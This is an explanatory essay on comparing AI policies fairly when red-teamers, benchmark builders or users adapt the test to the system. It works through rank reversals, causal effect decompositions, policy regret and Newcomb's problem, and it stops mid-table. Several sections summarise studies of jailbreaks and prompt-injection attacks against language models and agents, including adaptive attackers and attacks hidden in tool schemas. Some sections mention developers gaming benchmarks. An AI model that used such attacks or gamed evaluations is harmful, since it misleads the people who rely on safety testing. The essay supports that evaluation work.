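# Comparing AI policies fairly when the test environment adapts to the policy

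## What goes wrong when a test responds to the system being tested?

AI evaluation means running an AI system on chosen inputs and scoring what it does. Developers evaluate a model before they release it, customers look at evaluation results when they pick a product, and governments and safety researchers want to know which of two systems is more likely to do harm. Nearly all of these uses depend on comparing systems. The standard method is like a school exam. Every system gets the same questions, and the one with fewer mistakes ranks higher.

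In much of today's testing, the inputs depend on the system being tested, unlike in an exam with fixed questions. People who attack a chatbot to find its weak points try something else once it refuses. Benchmark builders discard questions that current models already answer. Customers discover what a product can do and ask for more of that. Two systems therefore rarely face the same inputs, and a gap between their scores can come from the systems, the inputs or both. "Fair" here means fair between the systems being compared, not between demographic groups.

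### Policies, situations and two kinds of test

A *policy* is what a system would do in every situation, including those it never encounters. A *system* is the product that has the policy, such as a chatbot together with its filters, and a *situation* is one input, conversation or task. A test is *fixed* if the testers choose the situations without regard to the system under test, and *adaptive* if the situations depend on how that system behaves.

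Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its failures, often refine their attacks as they go. In an OpenAI exercise from *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers did this against GPT-5-Mini, a version of it further trained on which instructions to prioritize, and that retrained version with a monitor on its outputs. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the retrained one and 7.1% once the monitor was added, and they made more attempts per task against the two retrained systems. The three percentages therefore come from different attacks and different amounts of effort. The extra effort cannot explain why the retrained systems did better, because it went into attacking them.

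An adversarially built benchmark adapts earlier, while its organisers are still collecting questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The organisers tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, which human experts then reviewed. The organisers call the resulting low scores "partially by design". Every model gets the same final questions, but the test is adaptive for the models used in the filtering and fixed for a later model with no tie to them.

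Users adapt too, usually without intending to test the system. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture with an image generator in at least ten tries. They randomly gave each person either the older model DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of its successor, DALL-E 3, without saying which. People whose prompts went to DALL-E 3 largely unaltered wrote 24% more text per prompt than the DALL-E 2 group and came closer to the target by a small margin, about 0.19 standard deviations. Running the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3 produced 51% of that improvement, and the rest came from the change in what people typed.

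### Notation

The failure rate of policy p on a mix of situations E is L(p, E), and R(p) is the mix that testers or users produce in response to p. A *same-situation comparison* scores policies A and B on the same mix, comparing L(A, E) with L(B, E). An *own-situation comparison* scores each policy on the mix it provokes, comparing L(A, R(A)) with L(B, R(B)). Either can be right, depending on what the evaluator wants to know.

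An evaluator can compare two policies in the same situations without using a fixed test, by running both on R(A), a set that one of them shaped. Jahani and colleagues did this when they gave the new model the prompts written for the old model.

R(p) also depends on who does the testing. *CART* (2026), a study of automated red-teaming, used each of seven models as attacker and as judge against one unchanged target, giving 49 pairings. The judge's scores steered the attacker's next probes, and an early success could pull the search towards similar strategies, so each pairing tested the same policy differently. A definition of R(p) must therefore specify who the testers are and what they can do.

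### One pair of policies, four verdicts

Suppose requests come in two types, X and Y. Policy A fails on 10% of X and 40% of Y. Policy B fails on 25% of X and 20% of Y. Neither policy changes in what follows.

On a fixed test with 80% X requests and 20% Y requests, A fails on 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% of requests and B fails on 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 20% = 24%, so A does better. But A does better only when X makes up more than four sevenths of the requests, about 57%. Below that share, B does better.

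Now suppose a tester probes each policy and then sends only the type of request on which it fails most often. A receives only Y and fails 40% of the time, while B receives only X and fails 25% of the time, so B now ranks ahead of A. This is a *rank reversal*, a change in which system does better that is caused by a change in the test and not in the systems. The tester raises A's failure rate by 24 percentage points but B's by only one, because B fails at nearly the same rate on both types. If some requests come from such testers and the rest keep to the 80/20 mix, the two policies fail equally often when testers send about 35% of the requests.

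A benchmark builder might instead collect the requests on which one policy fails and use them as the test. Each question or task in the test is an *item*, and the policy whose failures determine which items are included is the *source model*. If A is the source model and the builder starts with 1,000 requests in the 80/20 mix, A fails on 80 X requests and 80 Y requests, so the test has 160 items. A fails all of them by construction. If the two policies fail independently of each other within each type, B fails on a quarter of the 80 X items and a fifth of the 80 Y items. That is 36 failures, or 22.5%, so B looks far better than A.

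A test built from B's failures reverses the result. B fails on 200 X requests and 40 Y requests, so the test has 240 items and B's failure rate is 100%. A fails on 20 of the X items and 16 of the Y items, which is 36 out of 240, or 15%. These are the same 36 requests as before, the ones both policies fail, so only the denominator has changed.

| Test | Share of X and Y | A fails | B fails | Ahead |
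|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mix | 80% X, 20% Y | 16% | 24% | A |
| Tester moves to each policy's weakest type | A: all Y; B: all X | 40% | 25% | B |
| Items that A failed | 50% X, 50% Y | 100% | 22.5% | B |
| Items that B failed | 83% X, 17% Y | 15% | 100% | A |

A test built from A's failures raises A's failure rate in two ways. First, it changes the mix of request types, because half of A's failures are type Y, compared with a fifth of the original requests. On fresh requests in that half-and-half mix, A would fail 25% of the time and B 22.5%, so the new mix alone is enough to put B narrowly ahead. Second, the test contains only items that A got wrong, which raises A's failure rate from 25% to 100%. A policy that failed once in a million requests would also have a 100% failure rate on a test built from its own failures, so the source model's score on such a test doesn't show how often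 it fails.

The example assumes that the models fail independently. Real models often fail on the same items, especially when they share a base model, so filtering a test against one model raises the other's failure rate too. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that this filtering pushed the targeted model down the ranking and changed the order of the others.

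### Reversals between real systems

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, found a reversal much like the one in the first two rows of the table. They compared two ways of training a model to ignore instructions that an attacker plants in its input. BCT trains the model's outputs, and ACT trains its internal activations. On GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, a stock collection of attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% of the time against ACT. They then trained a separate attacker against each defended model, and the success rate rose to 57.4% against BCT but only to 37.0% against ACT.

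The two pairs of figures come from different sets of tasks, which may explain part of the swap. The study covered five models, and this is the only one for which it notes a swap. Even so, a buyer who had seen only the stock attacks would have chosen the defence that the trained attacker beat more often.

A different mix of attacks can change how models rank even if the test does not adapt. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ranks models by how often attacks on them succeed, once with the attacks in the data that an AI agent reads and once with the attacks in the schemas that describe its tools. Of 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) swapped order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank on one surface was little help in predicting its rank on the other.

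### What testers adapt to

Testers can adapt to a system's behavior, to its name or internals, or to the results of earlier tests. Distinguishing these cases is useful because they require different fixes.

Jahani and colleagues' participants adapted only to the system's behaviour, because they did not know which model they had and could react only to the images it returned. If they had been using two systems with identical policies, they would have typed the same sorts of prompts into both, apart from chance differences. Testers' persistence can also be an adaptation to behaviour. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its red-teamers found techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests in every system they tested. For biological misuse, however, the search took 40 times as long on one model as on another released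 six months earlier. When testers continue until they succeed, the success rate is of little use for comparing systems, and the comparison has to rest on the effort required.

When a test adapts to a system's name or internals, two systems that behave exactly alike can face different situations because one has a famous name or downloadable weights. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. The first cannot see which model is answering and must use one attack template against the whole pool, while the second knows the model and picks a template for it. On fresh runs, the informed attacker lowered the rate at which GPT-5.4 visibly recognised a planted instruction by 19.6 points. No other model's rate moved, but only GPT-5.4's had room to fall. Knowing the model's name helped because the attacker could look up its results from earlier runs, so this case mixes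 adaptation to the name with adaptation to past behaviour.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who can inspect everything inside a model, attackers who see the scores it assigns to possible outputs, and attackers who see only the final output. For each of 12 defences, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. This is a sensible way to find out whether a defence holds, but they warn that the resulting figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

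Earlier rounds of testing shape a test even when it isn't adapted to the system now taking it. ANLI, a benchmark on whether one sentence follows from another, grew in three rounds. In each round, people wrote items to fool a model trained on the data from the rounds before, so a model that takes ANLI today is tested on items written to exploit the weaknesses of earlier models. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started from 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models did too well on them, and kept the groups of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lowest. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) proves that a model's own vote in such a selection can never raise its score on the hard items kept, provided the same answers are used for the vote and the score.

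*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct attacks, which the attacker develops on the target system, from transfer attacks, which the attacker develops on another system. Transfer attacks are a fixed test for the target if the attacker ignores the target when choosing which ones to use. They are still an adaptive test for the system on which the attacker developed them, so a table that includes both systems compares a score from a fixed test with a score from an adaptive one.

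Developers also adapt their systems to tests, which is a different problem. A tester who adapts makes the mix E depend on the policy p, whereas a developer who trains towards a known benchmark makes p depend on E. The usual remedy for the developer's adaptation is to keep some questions secret. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam hold back a private set to detect this kind of gaming, and they list models released after the exam separately because the builders of those models could see the public questions. Secrecy doesn't correct for the tester's adaptation. If a question entered the exam because certain models failed it, it is still harder on those models than on the rest, even if it is private. ANLI has both kinds of adaptation, since its researchers trained each new model on the old items before the writers tried to fool it.

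## Should systems be scored on the same situations or on the ones each provokes?

The two kinds of comparison inform different decisions. A same-situation comparison, L(A, E) against L(B, E), shows how well two policies handle particular requests, so it suits a developer checking whether retraining fixed a known weakness. An own-situation comparison, L(A, R(A)) against L(B, R(B)), is closer to what a company needs when choosing which policy to release, because attackers will adapt to whichever one it releases.

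The own-situation comparison depends heavily on R, the rule that links a policy to the situations it provokes. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studies rules that give each policy its own mix of environments, and ranks the policies by their average results. It proves that, for a finite set of policies, some such rule can produce almost any ranking, because an evaluator who chooses each policy's mix separately can place its score anywhere between its worst and best results. The main exception is that no rule can rank policy A above policy B if B's worst result is better than A's best.

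In the example from the first section, A's failure rate can range from 10% to 40% and B's from 20% to 25%. The ranges overlap, so an evaluator who can choose R freely could rank either policy first.

### Splitting the gap between A and B

The adaptive tester in that example sends policy A only Y requests and policy B only X requests. Running both policies on both sets gives four failure rates.

| | Attack adapted to A (all Y) | Attack adapted to B (all X) |
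|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 40% | 10% |
| Policy B | 20% | 25% |

The own-situation comparison is between A's 40% and B's 25%. Each column is a same-situation comparison, and the two columns rank the policies in opposite orders. B's failure rate is 20 points lower than A's on the attack adapted to A, but 15 points higher on the attack adapted to B. Running both policies on the same attacks therefore doesn't settle which is better unless there is a reason to prefer one set of attacks.

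Replacing policy A with policy B changes the failure rate by 25 − 40 = −15 points. One way to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the attacker's change of plan is to hold the attack at Y while B replaces A. Failures then drop from 40% to 20%, a change of −20 points. When the attacker moves to X, failures rise to 25%, a change of +5 points.

If we reverse the two steps, the attack moves to X while A is still in place, and failures drop from 40% to 10%, a change of −30 points. Replacing A with B then raises them to 25%, a change of +15. Both orders give a total of −15, but they lead to different conclusions about B. In the first order, B is the better policy, and the attacker's move to X raises failures slightly. In the second, B is the worse policy, and the whole improvement comes from B drawing the attacker to X, a type of request that causes fewer failures under A.

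Both stories are correct, because the effect of changing the policy depends on which attack is in place, so no single amount belongs to the policy. Averaging the two orders gives −2.5 for the policy and −12.5 for the attacker. These add up to the full gap, but no test would produce either number. A report that splits a gap by changing one thing at a time should state the order. Jahani and colleagues' 51%, for example, comes from changing the image model first and the prompts second.

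### Direct and total effects

Causal inference, the study of how to measure causes from data, has standard names for these quantities. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains them with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The drug's *total effect* includes any effect of the extra aspirin. Its *controlled direct effect* is the difference the drug makes when the experimenter sets how much aspirin everyone takes. Its *natural direct effect* is the difference it makes when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Its *natural indirect effect* is the difference the extra aspirin makes when patients don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

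The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient would not take aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter supplies aspirin.

For AI systems, the policy corresponds to the drug and the mix of situations to the aspirin. Switching from A to B gives the following values.

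| Effect | What changes | Calculation | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Policy and attack | L(B, R(B)) − L(A, R(A)) | −15 points |
| Controlled direct, on the 80/20 mix | Policy only | L(B, E) − L(A, E) | +8 points |
| Natural direct | Policy only; the attack stays where A drew it | L(B, R(A)) − L(A, R(A)) | −20 points |
| Natural indirect | Attack only; A stays in place | L(A, R(B)) − L(A, R(A)) | −30 points |

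The natural direct and indirect effects add up to −50, but the total effect is −15. Pearl proves that the total equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change, from B back to A. Here that is −20 − (−5) = −15. The direct and indirect effects do add up to the total in linear models, where the effect of a new policy would be the same under every attack.

The natural effects also correspond to things a developer might do. In one of Pearl's examples, a firm considers hiding a decision from a competitor. Similarly, a developer could quietly replace A with B. Attackers would keep sending Y until they noticed, and failures would fall by 20 points in the meantime. Pearl's firm might also bluff, making the competitor believe it had taken a decision when it hadn't. A developer who kept A but convinced attackers that it was B would reduce failures by 30 points for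 as long as they believed it.

The natural direct effect is hard to measure in medicine because it requires knowing how the same patient would behave with and without the drug. It is easier to measure in software because an evaluator can give B the same prompts that A received, at least when no prompt depends on the system's earlier replies.

### Regret when the opponent reacts

The same choice arises in online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies repeated decisions. A player picks an action in each of T rounds and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 each time. The player's *regret* is their total loss minus the total loss of the best single action, repeated in every round. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out that this definition is ambiguous when an opponent reacts to the player's actions.

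Write fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the loss in round t, which may depend on all the player's actions so far. For a player who took actions x₁ to x_T, the two versions of regret are:

- ordinary regret: the sum of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), minus the smallest sum of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) that any single action y achieves
- policy regret: the sum of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), minus the smallest sum of fₜ(y, …, y) that any single action y achieves

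Ordinary regret keeps the opponent's moves as they were and replaces only the player's action in the current round with an alternative, y. Policy regret also changes the opponent's moves to what they would have been if the player had chosen y from the start. Both definitions use the average loss if the player randomises. Arora and colleagues object that ordinary regret describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another.

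In the running example, ordinary regret favors whichever policy the developer did not deploy. Suppose the developer deploys A, the tester sends 1,000 requests of type Y, and A fails 400 of them. B would have failed only 200 of the same requests, so the developer regrets not choosing B. But if the developer had deployed B, the tester would have sent 1,000 requests of type X. B would have failed 250 of those and A only 100, so the developer would regret not choosing A. Policy regret instead compares A's 400 failures on type Y with B's 250 on type X, the requests each policy provokes. It is 150 if the developer deployed A and zero if the developer deployed B.

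Ordinary regret can also reward bad behaviour. Arora and colleagues imagine an algorithm that finds an action after which the opponent makes every option equally terrible. By repeating that action, the algorithm keeps its regret low, because all the alternatives look just as bad in the situation it created. Similarly, a chatbot that provoked its users into asking for things no system could deliver would score well if the evaluator tested its rivals on those same requests.

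Whether a player can keep policy regret low depends on how long the opponent remembers. Arora and colleagues first consider an opponent with unlimited memory. It picks an action that the player has some chance p of taking in round one. If the player takes that action, the loss is 1 in every later round, whatever the player does. Otherwise, the loss is 0 in every round. Over T rounds, the player's expected loss grows in proportion to pT, although a different first action would have led to no loss. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions within a round have the same loss. No algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than T against every such opponent.

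A better result is possible if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the player's current action and the last m before it. The player can hold each action for a block of rounds and learn only from the block's average loss. Actions from before the block can affect at most its first m rounds, so longer blocks give more accurate measurements but fewer chances to learn. For a choice among a fixed number of actions over T rounds, Arora and colleagues balance accuracy against chances to learn by using blocks whose length grows as T^(1/3). Policy regret then grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. For the algorithm they start from, ordinary regret grows no faster than T^(1/2).

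Limiting the opponent's memory also helps make R(p) well defined. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) models the opponent as a map from the learner's last m policies to the opponent's next one. Once the learner has used the same policy for m episodes, the response settles, and an own-situation comparison needs this settled response. If memory has no limit, the response to p may depend on the policies used before it, however long p is used.

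*Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies policy regret to language-model systems that keep choosing among prompts and *adapters*, small add-ons to a model's weights, while in use. A coding agent that switches to a new configuration halfway through inherits the code that the old one wrote, so its later results don't measure the new configuration alone. Kim and colleagues therefore compare the system with the best single configuration, scored on the history it would have produced by itself. They split the system's excess loss into three parts: poor choices among the available configurations, the lack of better configurations to choose from, and the help or harm from a history that several configurations produced. They also construct a case with two configurations in which ordinary regret is zero and policy regret is T − 1, almost the largest possible.

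Their experiments show that low regret can go with poor performance. They used the model Qwen3.5-9B on Spider, a benchmark of database questions. A selector choosing among 6 text-only configurations had less regret than one choosing among 24 combinations of text and adapter, but it failed more often because its list left out the stronger options. Spider's questions don't affect one another, so this result doesn't measure the effect of inherited history. On SParC, where the questions form dialogues and the model sees its own earlier queries, switching much less often changed the expected loss only slightly. However, the dialogues are short and an earlier choice could matter for only four rounds, so the effect could be very different in a coding project that runs for weeks.

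### Worst cases and impossible items

An evaluator who doesn't know what situations a system will face might score it on the worst one. In the example, A's worst failure rate is 40% and B's is 25%, the same figures the tester found in the own-situation comparison. But if even one permitted situation is impossible to pass, such as a maze with no exit, every policy has a worst-case failure rate of 100%. Searching harder for failures makes this problem worse because it is more likely to turn up the impossible situation.

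Dennis and colleagues trained a program to build mazes for training a simulated agent. The program was rewarded when the agent scored badly, so it could do well by putting the goal out of reach. In a second experiment, an adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers removed the limits on those forces, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

Their remedy is *minimax regret*, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed as an alternative to Abraham Wald's worst-case rule. For each situation, the evaluator subtracts the best available policy's failure rate from the tested policy's. The tested policy's score is the largest of these gaps, and the policy with the lowest score wins. This kind of regret applies to a choice between policies under uncertainty and doesn't require repeated rounds.

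| Policy | Gap on X | Gap on Y | Gap on an impossible item | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 points |
| B | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 points |

B comes out ahead, and the impossible item doesn't affect the comparison because the best available policy fails it too. Dennis and colleagues give a starker example, in which one policy scores 0 in both of two environments and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The worst-case rule picks the first policy because its lowest score is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret picks the second because it falls at most 1 point short of the best available score in either environment, while the first policy falls up to 100 points short. They also prove that if the scores for success and failure are far enough apart, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret will choose a policy that does so.

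In practice nobody knows the best policy for every maze, so Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent to stand in for it and rewarded the maze-builder for the gap between the two agents' scores. Agents that trained on the resulting mazes later solved 40% of trials in an unfamiliar labyrinth, compared with 10% after worst-case training and none after training on random mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied agents that can learn to pursue a proxy instead of the true goal. In nearly every setting, an adversary that sought high regret was more likely than random sampling to pick levels where the two goals conflict. Both results are about training, but tests can also use situations that are possible to pass and that separate good policies from bad ones.

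Minimax regret has its own weaknesses, both of which come from comparing each policy with the best available one in each situation. Suppose a third policy, C, never fails on X and always fails on Y. Nobody would deploy it against a tester who looks for weak points, but it lowers the best failure rate on X from 10% to zero. This raises B's largest gap to 25 points and leaves A's at 20, so A now ranks ahead of B. This rank reversal occurs even though A, B and the situations are unchanged. A worst-case score avoids this problem because a policy's score doesn't depend on which other policies are being compared.

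Regret also doesn't measure weaknesses that all the available policies share. If every available model gives the same dangerous answer to a request, each has zero regret on it, as if the request had been impossible to handle well. Regret is useful for choosing among these models, but an evaluator still needs the plain failure rate to decide whether any of them is safe enough to release.

### Regret and exploitability scores for language models

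Recent benchmarks differ in what they use as the best available policy. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), a test of when AI agents should look something up, uses worlds small enough for a program to compute the best action at every step, so regret there means distance from a true optimum. Computing that optimum is rarely possible with open-ended language. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) uses regret to choose training prompts for language models and has to approximate the optimal policy, which is unknown. Studies of model selection often use the best model in the pool. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) warns that the same accuracy gap can be small on a task where the candidates differ widely and large on one where they are close together, so it also reports the gap as a share of the candidates' range.

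Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, test whether a model asks a simulated user good questions when a request is ambiguous. They score each model by its regret, or how far it falls short of a planning program that works within the benchmark's simplified version of the dialogue, and they caution that regret is relative to that planner. Llama 4 Scout identified what the user meant more often than DeepSeek V4 Flash (79.5% of dialogues against 73.2%) but had higher regret (0.56 against 0.39).

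This reversal comes from the benchmark's reward, which penalizes models for length and unhelpful questions, and not from the use of regret. Averaging regret over a shared set of items subtracts the same reference score from every model, so it can't change their order. The published figures support this: for all but one of the 16 entries, reward and regret add up to almost exactly 1. In the running example, using the better policy for each type of request would give a 12% failure rate on the 80/20 mix. A's average regret is therefore 4 points and B's is 12, so the gap between them is still 8. Regret can change a ranking when the evaluator uses the largest regret instead of the average, or rescales regret item by item.

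Game theory offers a score that depends on an opponent's reaction, namely how much the opponent can gain by studying a policy. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, measures this in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so good play requires unpredictability. A fixed opponent that played the equilibrium mix would be useless as a test here, because every policy earns the same on average against it, even one that always makes the same choice. Some rating schemes, such as that of *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), use game theory differently, by treating models and prompts as players.

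Foster instead used half of each model's answers to pick the opponent's best reply and the other half to measure how well that reply did, so the opponent got no credit for patterns that arose by chance. The models had access to a random-number tool. The opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against Qwen3.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, its gain was not distinguishable from zero. However, Foster collected only a quarter as many answers from the commercial models as from the open-weight ones, so the test could have missed a small gain.

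Averages can completely hide this kind of weakness. In one role in the symmetrical version of the game, without the tool, Gemma 4 chose whichever option came first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its answers. Foster had each option come first equally often, so the overall split was exactly 50/50, even though anyone who could see the prompt could have predicted every choice.

Foster's opponent was a calculation on saved answers, and it is still unclear whether real opponents would learn to exploit these habits. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained an agent to maximise its own reward against a fixed model in a two-player game. The agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after roughly 50 training steps, and a similar experiment with GPT-5 nano had a similar result. A new agent, trained against a model that cooperates with cooperative partners and retaliates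 against selfish ones, found no way to exploit that model and learned to cooperate, although a different training method might have found a weakness.

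## Does a system deserve credit for being given better opportunities?

An own-situation comparison gives each policy credit for the situations it leads to. If users explain themselves more clearly to one chatbot than to another, that chatbot faces an easier test and scores better. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether such advantages should count in favour of whoever receives them. Their standard example is a predictor who puts more money in front of some people than others, depending on what each person is going to do.

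### Newcomb's problem

A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A highly reliable predictor has already guessed the player's choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed one-boxing.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
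|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Robert Nozick, who first published the problem, saw two seemingly valid ways to reason about it. People who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty, which is a reason to take only the opaque box. But the million is either already there or not, and either way taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

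Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), you choose the action that does most to bring about what you want. You treat anything the action cannot affect, such as the contents of a sealed box, as fixed. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), you choose the action that is the best evidence that you will get what you want. A link between an action and an outcome counts even if the action does not cause the outcome.

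Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both weight each possible payoff by a probability and add up the results. Let K be a state of the world that the action cannot affect, such as the box being full. CDT uses P(K), the probability of K, and EDT uses P(K | A), the probability of K given that the agent takes action A. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, EDT values one-boxing at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and two-boxing at 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. CDT values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing, however likely the box is to be full.

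### The argument from riches

Over many games, one-boxers would average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?

David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. He said it wasn't available when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally.

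Lewis admitted that one-boxers could consistently reject this reply, and he called the dispute a standoff. He tried to imagine a predictor who rewarded whichever choice was irrational according to EDT. But once the predictor announces that a choice will come with a million, making that choice is good news, so EDT counts it as rational. An evidential agent can therefore never expect the irrational choice to come with the million.

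Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls the two-boxers' reply the *opportunity defence*. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 could otherwise have had nothing, while a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000. The defence is that they had different options, so comparing their winnings does not show who chose better.

*Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells 2019) supports this defence with a game in which an observer fills the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed players tend to take one box and everyone else takes both. The blue-eyed players get rich, but their wealth is no evidence that they chose well, because they would have been $1,000 richer each time if they had taken both boxes.

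The game shows that the richer player is not always the one who chose better. But a blue-eyed player who switched permanently to two-boxing would keep the observer's favour and gain $1,000 a game, whereas a one-boxer who made the same switch in Newcomb's problem would usually find the opaque box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) similarly say in *Functional Decision Theory* that Newcomb's predictor responds to the decision it expects, not to how the agent reaches it. Wells could answer that in any single game it is too late to switch, because the predictor has already acted.

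Ahmed attacks the opportunity defence with a case adapted from the debate about free will. Jones can press button O, which pays $1,000, or button M, which normally pays nothing. If a chip in his brain detects a pattern that always precedes a decision to press M, a man called Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1 million. Jones presses O and gets only $1,000.

Ahmed argues that Jones had the opportunity to press M, because nobody was stopping him. But he had no opportunity to press M without getting the million, because Black stood ready to prevent that, so he had an opportunity to get the million. The argument assumes that someone who stands ready to block an outcome removes the opportunity for it, even if he never has to act. Many philosophers accept this in the free-will cases, and Ahmed's conclusion applies only to those who do.

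A two-boxer can reply that the two premises hold different things fixed. The chip had not detected the pattern, so with Jones's brain as it was, pressing M would have paid nothing. The million was available to him only if we let the earlier brain pattern vary along with his choice, and the two sides disagree about whether to do that.

### Giving each player the other's boxes

Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe proposes comparing their choices over the same series of boxes. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the average winnings are:

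| | Boxes that one-boxers face (90% full) | Boxes that two-boxers face (10% full) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Two-boxing | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Each column is a same-situation comparison, and two-boxing wins both by $1,000. One-boxing wins the own-situation comparison by $799,000, with $900,000 against $101,000. Unlike with policies A and B, the two same-situation comparisons agree, but the own-situation comparison gives the opposite answer.

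Switching from two-boxing to one-boxing loses $1,000 because the agent leaves a box behind, and gains $800,000 because the boxes are filled differently. These amounts are the same whichever change is counted first. Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the one-boxer deserves credit for the $800,000.

Erica answers Chloe with a game in which the predictor guesses which of two doors, black or white, the player will open, and hides $100 behind the other. The predictor is right 80% of the time. A player who always opens the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white door in the same games. The same holds with the doors swapped, so both choices fail under Chloe's rule, as A and B did under ordinary regret.

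Chloe tries choosing each door half the time. The money is then behind each door equally often, so every strategy appears to earn $50 a game. But the predictor still anticipates 80% of her choices, so she earns $20. She would earn $50 only if the predictor could not anticipate her. Replaying attacks made on one chatbot against another can mislead in the same way, because the attacker had studied only the first.

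Chloe finally gives up on equal opportunities and proposes measuring the wealth each choice creates, which is the player's average winnings minus what the other option would have won in the same games. Two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing destroys $1,000. Choosing either door destroys $60, so both are acceptable.

Erica tests the proposal with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if a predictor expected the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time.

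| Choice | Average winnings | The other envelope would have paid | Wealth destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Always Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Chloe's rule requires her to take X, which leaves her with half as much as Erica. She accepts this because she thinks circumstances can favor irrational people. Her rule may be a reasonable measure of how well someone uses what they are given, but it is a poor guide to which habit to adopt, since envelope X contains the $90 only for people who habitually leave it behind.

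### A game with equal opportunities

Wells tries to build the case that Lewis could not find, in which the evidential agent ends up poorer despite having the same opportunities. In the basic game, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. A player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. On average, taking it for free gains $1,000 and buying it loses $2,000.

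Wells then adds a predictor, who guesses whether the player will buy the box and sets a light:

- The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the player to take it for free.
- The light is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the player to buy it.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Eva follows EDT, Casey follows CDT, and each knows how she will reason later. If the predictor is perfect, Eva would value her options as follows after looking:

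| Light | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | Cheque certain: +$3,000 | Two-thirds chance of the cheque: +$2,667 |
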